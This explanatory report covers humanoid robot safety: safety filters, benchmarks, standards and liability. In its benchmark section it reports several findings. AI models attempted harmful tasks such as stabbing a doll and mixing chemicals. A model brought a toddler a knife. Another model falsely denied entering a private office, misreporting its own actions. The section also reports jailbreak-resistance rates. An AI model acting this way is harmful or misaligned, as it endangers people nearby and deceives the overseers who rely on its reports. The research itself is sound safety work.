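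A filter can enforce a limit only if engineers can write it as a safety function, a number that the robot calculates from things it can measure. Limits on speed, force and distance qualify. A rule against giving a resident the wrong pill is harder to write this way, because the right pill depends on the prescription, the time of the last dose and what else the resident has taken. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a 2025 Google DeepMind report, describes commonsense constraints of this kind as innumerable. It proposes that the AI model reason about them before it acts and leave collision avoidance to lower-level safety systems.

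Engineers can sometimes turn a question of meaning into a measurement. A thermometer in the tap gives the filter a temperature to check, and a valve that mixes in cold water would protect the resident without any robot software. A pharmacy could put a barcode on each packet of pills, and the robot could refuse to deliver a packet whose code didn't match the resident's. These are good solutions, but each covers one hazard in one place, and somebody has to anticipate that hazard. Anticipating hazards is much easier when a robot works in a care home with fixed routines than when it is sold to do whatever its owner asks.

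Some physical limits also depend on which objects are involved. If a robot's hand is allowed to press with 50 newtons, that force spread over 10 square centimetres of soft palm is 5 newtons per square centimetre. If the hand holds a knife whose edge is a tenth of a millimetre wide and touches skin along 2 centimetres, the same force produces 2,500 newtons per square centimetre. A force cap that is strict for an empty hand therefore gives almost no protection when the hand is holding a blade. To set the right cap, the filter needs information about what the robot is holding, which usually comes from a learned vision system.

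### How well AI models judge physical danger

For harms that no filter covers, people have to rely on the AI model's own judgement. Google DeepMind has built a series of tests of that judgement called ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a three-part test in which models assess the risk of injury in a described situation, try to follow a particular robot's physical limits, and watch videos for danger as it develops. The scenarios draw on records of real injuries, and the videos are AI-generated.

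The models in that study had trouble staying within the physical limits of a particular robot's body. They also did worse with video than with text. Small models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem for robot makers because a model has to be small to run quickly on the robot itself. The project's website, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, describes a training method that improved results by teaching models to reason explicitly about the limits in their instructions. Much stronger models have appeared since 2025, so these results are best read as a starting point.

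The next version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the decisions of a model that directs a robot through a long task. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The July announcement calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 Google's safest robotics model yet in following safety constraints and responding to people nearby, but gives no scores. The model can stop a robot if someone comes too close, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the company's person-detection feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, similarly argues that passing ASIMOV-Agentic would not certify a complete system or settle what a robot may do at a particular site.

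The latest test in the series, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026. It covers jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Google reported 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). This is a strong result, but about one attempt in 200 still succeeded. At that rate, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

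Resisting tricks is also a different skill from refusing a plainly dangerous request. In September 2026 a group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, which put three AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2) in control of real two-armed robots and asked them to do five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each model was given each task 20 times, so that model refused that task every time and the other 280 trials produced two refusals.

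*AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) describes tests in which the tasks included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals, and the researchers used no jailbreaks. The 97% figure is hard to reconcile with 22 refusals in 300 trials, unless the models sometimes refused and then tried anyway, or the figure leaves out some of the trials. Mixing the chemicals could harm anyone in the room, though a defender of the models could object that stabbing a doll hurts nobody.

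A model may also cause harm because it misunderstands its surroundings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were described in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so this isn't an estimate of what would happen in real homes. Still, the difference between the text and robot results is a strong reason for makers not to rely on a model's good record as a chatbot.

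In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. An accident investigator would therefore need logs that the model didn't write. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that researchers from Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford had already argued in *Science Robotics* that efforts to align AI with human values were falling dangerously short in robots.

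None of these tests measures the rate of harm per hour, which a safety rating requires. Suppose a home robot receives 20 requests a day, one request in 100 hides a danger, and the model catches 99% of the dangerous ones. The robot would face 73 dangerous requests a year and miss about 0.7 of them. A fleet of 10,000 such robots would miss about 7,300 a year. Most of these misses might be harmless, but the failure rate is far higher than engineers accept in an emergency stop.

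A manufacturer could make the model more cautious, but owners would quickly notice. If the model wrongly refused 5% of harmless requests, the same robot would turn down about one a day. A family might tolerate that from a robot that otherwise did all the housework, but they would be much less patient if it was also slow.

### Which limits can be strict at low cost

Strict caps on speed and force near people are among the limits that reduce a robot's output least, because they apply only when someone is close. If a person is within reach for 5% of a robot's working time and the robot then moves at a quarter of its usual speed, it loses at most 3.75% of its output. Most warehouse operators could accept that. In a kitchen where someone is within reach 60% of the time, the same speed cap could reduce output by 45%. Many owners would probably still accept a robot that slows down near people, since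 it can do much of its work while the family is out.

Some task limits also take away little of a robot's usefulness. A maker can limit water temperature with almost no loss, and can rule out giving medicine or lifting people without affecting most customers. But the customers who most need a robot, such as frail people living alone, may want help with those tasks. To serve them, a maker has to relax the rule or build a safer way to do each task.

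Wide separation distances make robots less useful where they share a small space with people. The distance needed depends largely on stopping time, so better engineering could reduce it without making anyone less safe. Cutting the braking time from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds in the earlier example reduces the area to keep clear by 69%. Wheels are the easiest way to shorten braking time, but they are poorly suited to stairs and uneven ground. The maker of a heavy legged robot must currently either require a large clear space or rely on a balance controller that nobody has rated. A light body reduces the harm from a fall whatever the software does, but it also limits what the robot can lift.

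No filter can strictly bound harm that depends on meaning while the robot accepts any request. A maker can permit fewer tasks, which makes the robot less general, or trust a model that still makes errors too often for a safety function. The second option will become more tempting as models improve.

The three forecasts could therefore each be right about a different limit on the same robot. Makers can accept strict default caps on hand speed and force, and they have little to gain from loosening them. Competition and impatient users will put the most pressure on stopping distance, because it can take up a quarter of the working day and a buyer can't determine it by looking at the robot.

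## Whether standards and market rules will set a minimum

A common minimum would weaken the competition argument, because a careful maker's rivals would have to meet the same limits. It would also give makers a reason to refuse customers who ask for looser limits. Committees and governments are writing such rules, but by December 2026 nobody had published a safety standard specifically for walking robots. Some drafts also let makers choose the limits.

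### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The standards body ISO has no inspectors and can't fine anyone. Its standards become binding when someone with power over a maker or an employer refers to them.

Governments can set a minimum by law. The European Union's product laws state broad duties, such as designing a control system so that a fault doesn't create a hazard. A harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has cited, supplies the detail. The law presumes that a product that follows the standard meets the duties the standard covers. A maker may use another method but must then show that the method is good enough. China goes further by making some of its national standards compulsory, and companies there may not make, import or sell a product that fails one.

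A standard can also bind through contracts. If a carmaker writes one into a purchase order, the supplier must deliver a robot that complies. Insurers can ask for a certificate before they cover a site. After an injury, a court may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful maker would have done.

All of these routes work better if the standard sets a requirement people can check. For example, a customer can hire a laboratory to test whether a robot stays under a limit on the force of a blow to the chest. But if the standard only requires a risk assessment, the supplier can fulfil the contract by producing one, and two suppliers who honestly assess the same hazard could choose separation distances of half a metre and two metres.

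### What the four main standards would fix

| Standard | Robots covered | Stage in late 2026 | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robot arms | Published | Contact limits, functional safety and cybersecurity, but not walking or falling |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft, due around mid-2028 | Safety requirements for the robot itself, still under negotiation |
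| ISO 13482 (revision) | Personal care and other service robots | Final approval | Hazard identification and risk assessment, without limits or test methods |
| IEC 63682 | Household robots | Draft, out for comment in January 2026 | Safety requirements specific to household robots |

ISO 25785-1 is the most important of these for humanoids in factories and warehouses. According to ISO's original proposal, no existing standard covered the risks of industrial robots that have to balance. The standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites.

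According to ISO's summary, the new standard will exclude homes and places open to the public, such as a car showroom where a humanoid greets customers. It will also exclude any robot whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a human operator, even in a warehouse, though the same robot would be covered once it began to navigate by itself. A humanoid on a wide, stable wheeled base falls under a separate ISO project for other industrial mobile robots, which had only reached the working-draft stage.

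ISO also plans a separate project, Part 2, on integrating these robots into a site, so the rules for integrators may arrive after the rules for the robots themselves.

The three-year timetable that Novanta describes would bring Part 1 out in about July 2028. Aaron Prather, who led the IEEE study of humanoid standards, estimated that standards would take another 18 to 36 months, which means between March 2027 and September 2028 (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). The committee draft still needs a wider ISO vote and final approval. European committees are preparing their own edition in parallel, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. That edition would give makers a presumption of conformity only after the EU cited it.

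Oitzman argued that companies could not safely deploy humanoids alongside people until the new standards were ready, and that the wait would reduce the pressure to rush. Companies have since shipped tens of thousands of humanoids, though few for ordinary work among people. That argument will face a harder test in mid-2027, when Agility Robotics plans to deliver Digit 5 to its first customers, about a year before ISO 25785-1 is due.

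### What a contact limit means for a humanoid

Of the four standards, only ISO 10218 already gives buyers published limits for contact with people. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes a revision that took nearly eight years and absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a separate document on collaborative robots. That document listed how hard a robot may press on or strike different parts of the body. For the chest, it allowed 140 newtons of steady force and 280 newtons in a brief blow. The limits are based on the onset of pain, which comes well before serious injury.

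Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit. ISO/TS 15066 treats the body as a spring of stiffness k, so a blow that peaks at force F transfers an energy of F²/2k. With a chest stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, 280 newtons corresponds to about 1.6 joules. The highest permitted speed is then:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

Using the document's figure of 40 kg for the mass behind the chest, a robot arm with a moving mass of 5 kg could hit the chest at up to 0.84 metres a second. For a whole robot walking into someone as a single rigid mass, the same formula would allow 0.43 metres a second for the 30 kg NEO and 0.32 for the 129 kg Digit 5. The formula was meant for arms, so the whole-robot figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a standard with the same pain limits would restrict a heavy humanoid to about a quarter of normal walking pace whenever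 it might bump into someone.

A speed cap does little about falls. If Digit 5 fell, it would release more than 600 times the energy that the chest limit allows, although only part of that energy would go into the person underneath. ISO 10218 can set limits for a humanoid's arms, but falls are left for ISO 25785-1.

### Standards for homes

The existing safety standard, ISO 13482, is 12 years old. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that the standard's revision identifies hazards without turning them into enforceable rules, because it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no enforcement mechanism. The revision was heading for final approval in May 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide to five relevant ISO texts, reported in September that none of them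 had been published.

IEC 63682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), could be more specific. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) lists a draft for comment with the subtitle "Safety – Particular requirements". The IEC uses the same phrase in its standards for household appliances, which usually contain limits and tests, such as how hot a surface may get. An appliance standard is better suited to preventing shocks, burns and trapped fingers than to setting rules about whether a robot should hand a knife to a young child.

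None of the four standards is known to include a pass-or-fail test for a language-driven planner. Lee notes that guidance related to ISO 13482 recognises incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard, but a maker can acknowledge a hazard without showing how often its robot causes it. ISO 10218 now has cybersecurity requirements, which may help keep strangers out of the settings but are less likely to stop an owner or maker who has the password.

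### How strict the rules should be

Novanta, which supplies parts to robot makers, belongs to the ISO working group drafting the humanoid standard. It describes the group as manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts. Novanta wants the standard to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them, because overly prescriptive rules might not fit AI-driven control systems that are changing quickly.

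There are good engineering reasons to base safety limits on measured performance. If a standard required every humanoid to stay two metres from people, a maker that halved its robot's stopping time would gain nothing. Under a rule based on measured stopping distance, that robot could work closer to people.

Lee objects that somebody still has to decide what counts as safe, and for whom. He asks whose gait should set the baseline. The usual safety distance allows for a person moving at 1.6 metres a second. A child running at 3 metres a second would cover nearly twice as much ground before a robot stopped, so a distance that is safe for an adult worker may be far too short in a home. Lee argues that the working groups don't systematically represent the people most affected by home robots, especially older adults.

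His wider proposal, to assess the whole relationship between robot and person, would be much harder to turn into a test. But the committees could deal with part of the problem now by testing robots with crouching children, people using walking frames and people who move unpredictably.

Agility Robotics also prefers flexible rules. Le Fil Robotique reports that its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has urged American policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding regulation. This is a little surprising from the company most committed to using safety as a selling point, since a compulsory minimum would impose costs on its less careful rivals. Johnson may fear that regulators would write poor rules, or that fixed rules would delay Digit 5. Makers that plan to be strict may not want the law to require the same of their rivals.

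The IEEE study group had more than 60 members and spent over a year on its recommendations. It called for a shared classification of humanoids, measurable standards for stability, and guidance on how people and robots interact. Prather and Keller propose that ASTM International, the standards body where Prather works, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures, and ISO on safety thresholds. They warn that the organisations have to develop these together, because separate efforts could produce conflicting requirements.

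This division would help make a flexible standard checkable. For example, ISO could require a humanoid to stop without falling in at least 99.9% of attempts, at full speed and with a full load, and let the maker decide how. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 stops in a row without a failure. The Siemens researchers who cut a small humanoid's connection to its safety controller tested 12 stops. If ISO publishes its thresholds before ASTM has matching test methods, makers will be able to claim compliance based on very different tests.

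### The EU Machinery Regulation

Europe will have binding law before it has the standards that explain how to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines sold in the EU, including humanoids imported from China.

Annex III of the Regulation sets clear rules on who may loosen a robot's limits. Control systems must withstand faults, foreseeable human mistakes and foreseeable malicious attacks without creating a hazard. The maker must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the operator nor the machine's own learning may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. Under this rule, it would be hard to legally sell a humanoid that let users turn off its separation distance through an unprotected menu.

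The same annex requires protection against accidental or deliberate corruption of the software and data a machine needs to be safe. The machine must identify its safety software and record evidence of changes to its software or configuration, authorized or not. A log of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years so that national authorities can check compliance. These duties supply much of the change history that customers of Unitree, AgiBot and 1X aren't promised now, but customers and injured people have no general right to see the five-year log.

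The Regulation doesn't specify how strict the original limits must be. A maker could set a fairly permissive limit, such as a separation distance of half a metre, if it justified the choice in the risk assessment. It could also loosen the limit later through a planned update, if the robot still met the essential requirements. Someone else who makes a large enough change may take on the maker's duties.

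In the European Union, makers of most machines assess their own products, but for categories in Part A of Annex I they must involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. Part A includes systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The EU defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk.

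These definitions could affect three parts of a humanoid differently:

- A neural network that detects people so that the robot can stop performs a safety function fairly clearly.
- A learned balance controller may perform one too, since a legged robot needs it to carry out a protective stop without falling.
- A language-driven planner probably does not, as long as the maker relies on a separate layer for protection.

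The word "self-evolving" is less clear. A narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning after delivery, while a broader one covers any safety function produced by machine learning. Most makers train a network at the factory and then freeze it until the next update, so under the narrow reading they could avoid compulsory outside assessment of even the network that detects people. For humanoids, the choice between these readings may matter more than anything else in the Regulation.

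### Which robots could escape it

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. Makers of robot vacuum cleaners generally follow those laws instead, and the maker of a home humanoid with Wi-Fi might argue that its robot is also a household appliance. The robot would still have to meet general product safety law, but not the Regulation's detailed rules on safety settings and logs. A regulator could answer that a machine that walks and can lift a heavy suitcase with its hands is much more than an appliance. Until regulators or courts settle the question, the strictest European rules may not apply to robots in the home, where buyers have the least protection.

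Machines designed specially for research and temporary laboratory use are also exempt. That exemption would suit a custom research robot, but the case for exempting a standard humanoid sold to a university is weaker.

The term "general-purpose" may create another gap. The Regulation defines machinery as an assembly for a specific application, and treats a product that can't perform a specific application by itself as partly completed machinery. A maker that sold a humanoid as partly completed machinery could leave much of the final assessment to the integrator. It couldn't do so if the robot lacked only the software for its intended application, because the European Union still counts such an assembly as machinery.

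Member states can't easily fill these gaps with stricter product rules, since they may not block machines that comply with the Regulation, but they can set requirements for how people install and use machines. The European Commission can also add a category to Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and lacks harmonised standards, or if methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Walking humanoids seem to meet both conditions. But the Commission also has to consider accident data, which member states submit every five years. The first deadline was in July 2025, before most of today's humanoids had shipped. A member state can raise a concern sooner, which the Commission would have to examine immediately.

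### The AI Act's revised timetable

The EU's AI Act would have placed a second set of duties on AI that performs safety functions in machines. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI systems inside products, a year later than originally planned.

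The European Union also moved machinery into a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date in August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the relevant articles, which call for rules on areas such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Incident reports would start to supply the injury data that humanoid buyers and makers now lack.

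Trade unionists think the change leaves workers exposed. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, and that leaves no record to explain the failure. They call the period until August 2028 a two-year limbo and object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. The digital rights group EDRi also opposed the change in *AI Omnibus deal*.

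*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a more reassuring account. It explains that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and that the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply in the meantime. Makers can also use AI Act standards during the transition to show that they comply.

Moving machinery out of the AI Act will probably make little difference for humanoids before August 2028, because under the new timetable the high-risk duties for products would not have applied before then. The danger is that the Commission writes weaker requirements or finishes late. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have two months to object to the Commission's text and can extend that period by two more, so the Commission has to adopt it by about spring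 2028.

The AI Act generally treats AI inside a product as high-risk only if the product's own law requires outside assessment. If frozen networks don't count as "self-evolving" and so fall outside Part A of the Machinery Regulation, they could avoid both assessment by a notified body and the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

### China's plans for compulsory standards

China has moved quickly to plan its standards. In February 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a standards system for humanoid robots. According to Robotics and Automation News, the system's safety provisions include emergency stops, limits on force and a predictable response to faults. A robot that loses its connection should default to a safe state, such as freezing or slowly lowering its arms. Freezing in mid-step, however, could make it fall.

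A standards system is mostly a plan for standards that committees will write. In August, MIIT proposed writing at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft covered testing, grading of abilities, safety and unique identifiers for robots. Beijing already has a voluntary grading standard with five levels, from simple programmed actions to full autonomy. The levels describe capability, so a higher-level robot isn't necessarily safer.

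The compulsory standards are at an even earlier stage. In *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), MIIT asks for comments between 3 and 9 December on whether to begin nine standards projects. Officials haven't yet published any limits. 周 and 张 report that the planned ethics standard would require each robot to carry a unique code that nobody can alter. The code would help investigators identify a robot after an accident, but it wouldn't record who had changed the robot's speed limit.

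Chinese committees commonly take about two years to draft a compulsory standard, and companies then get time to adapt. The first such standards for humanoids are therefore unlikely to apply before 2028 and may well not apply until 2029. They could also affect robots sold outside China's large market, because Chinese makers might use the same limits in the robots they export.

Makers will have a strong say in setting those limits. The committee behind the February system has more than 120 members from companies, research institutes and government. Its deputy directors include AgiBot's co-founder Peng Zhihui and Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing. They know what their robots can do, which should make the rules practical. But they run the two companies that ship the most humanoids, and a strict force limit could require them to redesign their products.

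### The United States and the framework that may not exist

American workplace law puts responsibility for safety mainly on the employer. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standards for the robotics industry, according to its *Robotics* page. Its general rules still apply, including those on guarding machines and cutting off their energy during repairs. The page also lists voluntary robot standards but notes that they are not OSHA regulations.

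When no specific rule applies, inspectors can use the general duty clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Control Design's *Educating OSHA compliance officers on robot safety* explains that a citation requires a violation of an applicable standard or the general duty clause, a hazard, and a worker exposed to it. Once ISO 25785-1 is published, employers will find it harder to argue that nobody recognised the danger of a falling humanoid. Until then, inspectors have to rely on more general evidence that the hazard is recognised.

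OSHA's technical manual on industrial robots, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, prepares the agency's inspectors to visit sites with robot arms, collaborative robots and mobile robots. The law firm Orr & Reno notes in *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* that the manual is not a rule, though OSHA may use it to support a citation.

The website Humanoid Intel reports that OSHA published a 47-page guidance document on humanoids on 8 January 2026. According to the site, the document covers three operating modes, force limits, staff training and a requirement to keep 60 seconds of sensor records from before an injury. OSHA's robotics pages list no such document, and Humanoid Intel doesn't link to one. The site also describes the guidance as non-binding while presenting many of its contents as requirements. The document probably doesn't exist, and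 buyers shouldn't treat those force limits or logging rules as American policy.

Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Association for Advancing Automation completed a series of American standards on industrial mobile robots with a part on the duties of the companies that use them. These standards are voluntary, but a customer can write them into its contracts and procedures.

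Families have less protection than workers. OSHA's duties don't cover a household that buys a robot to do its chores. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if a product turns out to be dangerous, but it doesn't generally approve products before sale. 1X can therefore deliver NEO to American homes without first showing a federal safety agency the robot's separation distance and grip limit, or the rules on who may change them. The new American restrictions on imported robots don't require this either, because they depend on where a robot was made.

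### A gap until 2028, then a patchwork

The table shows the rules likely to govern a walking humanoid if the current timetables hold. Delays are more likely than early completion, especially for standards that need international votes.

| Place | January 2027 to mid-2028 | Late 2028 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| EU workplaces | Binding duties on settings, logs and control systems, without a specific standard for walking robots | ISO 25785-1 as a possible harmonised standard, plus new AI requirements |
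| EU homes | General product safety law, with the Machinery Regulation's coverage open to dispute | The same, with new service and household standards |
| China | Mostly voluntary standards | The first compulsory humanoid standards, if drafting goes to plan |
| US workplaces | The employer's general duties | The same duties, with ISO 25785-1 as evidence of good practice |
| US homes | Recalls after problems appear | Probably the same, with voluntary household standards |

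No published standard sets a separation distance, a stopping test or a fall test for a walking humanoid, even where the law requires the robot to be safe. This gap lasts until mid-2028. From January 2027, Europe's rules on changing settings should make defaults harder to loosen, but they will do less to make the limits strict in the first place.

Between 2028 and 2030, standards and market rules will most likely set a minimum in some markets but not others. Large European and American employers will probably ask for ISO 25785-1 in their contracts, and makers that want to sell to them will have to comply. Makers could then apply the same limits everywhere to avoid paying for separate safety designs. But software limits are easy to vary by country, so a maker could also ship the same robot with strict settings in Germany and looser ones in markets where no one checks.

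A common safety minimum for home robots looks unlikely before 2030. The ISO 13482 revision could be published soon, but it would let manufacturers choose their own numerical limits. IEC 63682 might set some physical limits, and China's mechanical standard might set more. If neither does, families' best protection will be manufacturers' concern about what an injury would cost them.

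## Who pays when a humanoid injures someone

The threat of a lawsuit makes a maker cautious only if the maker expects to pay for much of the harm. How much it pays depends on the country, the cause of the accident and who last changed the robot's settings.

Suppose a warehouse worker steps out from behind some shelves. A humanoid carrying a bin detects her too late and knocks her down, and she breaks her hip. The robot may have been on its factory settings, which limit it to 0.5 metres a second near people. Or the warehouse manager may have raised the limit a month earlier to 1 metre a second, so the robot hit her with four times the energy.

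PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* notes that one incident can lead to claims against the hardware maker, the software developer and the company operating the robot. The worker might also blame the robot's owner or the integrator that routed it past the shelves. One company may have several of these roles. For example, Agility Robotics plans to both rent out and sell Digit 5, according to Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. If a rented Digit injured someone, Agility would be its owner as well as its maker, and would have to explain why a customer was able to raise the cap.

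### European law and the factory settings

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving the maker was careless. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Claims Journal reports that Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, so the robots it supplies there should come under the new rules. Humanoids already on the European market stay under the 1985 rules.

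EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the Directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, the injured worker would have to sue under its existing law, because a directive doesn't by itself give one private party rights against another. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A robot that walks into a worker at its factory settings may well be defective, but the worker still has to prove the defect, her injury and that one caused the other. Much of the evidence will be in the maker's logs. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker doesn't comply.

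The court must also presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. A missing log can be enough to establish that presumption if the law required the product to keep one. Europe's rules on recording changes to machine software therefore affect compensation as well as inspections.

Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The worker then only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury, and does not have to explain how the robot's neural networks work. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions, which gives it a reason to keep good records of what the robot detected and which limits were in force.

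The worker can also sue the supplier of the AI model. The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system as a manufacturer. If a defective model made the robot defective, she can claim the full amount from either the robot's maker or the model's supplier. A robot maker that builds in free, non-commercial software is liable for its defects, while the volunteers who wrote it are not. If the robot's maker is outside the EU, as most humanoid makers are, she can also claim from the importer.

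The European Parliament and Council gave a voice-assistant service as an example of a digital service that counts as part of a product. A cloud-based language-driven planner seems to fit that description. They also noted that a product could be defective if losing its internet connection makes it unsafe, so the maker of a humanoid that fell over whenever the Wi-Fi failed could not simply blame the network.

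Makers of older machines could often escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software under the maker's control, including an update or the lack of one needed for safety. If the maker itself had raised the cap to 1 metre a second by remote update, its liability would be much the same as if it had shipped the robot with that cap. It may have a defence if it supplied a safety update that the owner never installed.

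A maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For a connected robot, that time includes the whole period the maker keeps control of it, which may last for years. Member states can remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

Under the Directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Unitree asks people to keep a sufficient distance from its G1, but that request alone would not defeat an injury claim.

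### European law after someone raises the cap

If the warehouse manager raised the speed through a menu that the maker provided, the maker's legal position hardly changes. The Directive treats a change as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. The maker could still win by proving that the robot was safe enough at the higher speed, but not by proving only that the customer chose that speed.

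If the manager broke through a software lock, the maker could argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The worker might reply that the lock was too weak, so the robot was defective from the start. The Directive requires makers to allow for foreseeable misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and gives lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children as examples. Deliberately defeating a lock is very different from both. But makers would struggle to call it unforeseeable, because respondents to a German survey estimated that people bypass safeguards on more than a quarter of machines. Courts will have to decide how strong the lock should have been.

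Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can become liable as a manufacturer. Product-safety law defines which changes are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a change is substantial under the Directive if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger or changes its nature.

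Under this test, a maker that carefully assessed what would happen if customers raised the cap might find it harder to pass responsibility to them than a maker that never considered the possibility. But a court could still find the careless maker's robot defective because its design didn't account for such an obvious change.

The person who modifies the robot must also supply it to others or put it into service in the course of a commercial activity. A firm that speeds up humanoids and rents them out for events would probably qualify. A family that speeds up its own robot almost certainly would not, although a visitor injured by the robot could still sue the family for negligence under national law. The warehouse is a harder case because it uses the robot commercially but does not supply it to anyone.

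If the robot was defective as well as badly adjusted, the manager's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the worker. The same rule would help a child whose parent had raised the cap on a defective home robot. If the robot injured the parent instead, the court could reduce the compensation because the parent was partly at fault.

The Directive's no-fault rule applies to makers and suppliers, not to companies that only operate robots. *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?* (Singh, 2026) describes a European Parliament analysis that called for risk-based strict liability for operators and compulsory insurance. Those rules would give the warehouse a stronger reason to leave the cap alone, since it has day-to-day control of the robot's routes, maintenance and settings.

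### American design claims

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. In many states, a person who claims a design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Courts in other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and some states allow either argument.

If the robot was running on its factory settings, the worker's lawyers might propose a wider separation distance or a design that stops sooner. They would need engineers to show that the alternative was practical and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The maker could answer that a wider distance would have made the robot stop so often that it became useless.

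An injured worker has an easier case if the robot has both a cautious mode and a fast mode and ships with the fast mode as the default. The maker can't claim that a safer alternative was technically impossible, because it has already built one. It would have to argue that the extra output was worth the extra risk, which is an uncomfortable argument to make to a jury in an injury case.

The worker could also claim that the maker failed to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. An instruction to keep clear might help the maker if the danger was simply that the robot was heavy, but it would help much less if the maker knew that the robot often failed to detect people who stepped out from behind shelves. Internal warnings, such as those Gruendel says he gave Figure, could show what a maker knew and support a claim for punitive damages.

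Product liability law applies more clearly to a robot than to the AI model inside it. American courts have disagreed about whether software alone is a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. The worker would have a simpler case against the company that sold the complete robot than against the model's developer.

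### Alteration and the employer's immunity

Once the manager has raised the cap, the maker can argue that the alteration caused the injury. Three New York cases about ordinary machines show that liability may depend heavily on how the customer made the change.

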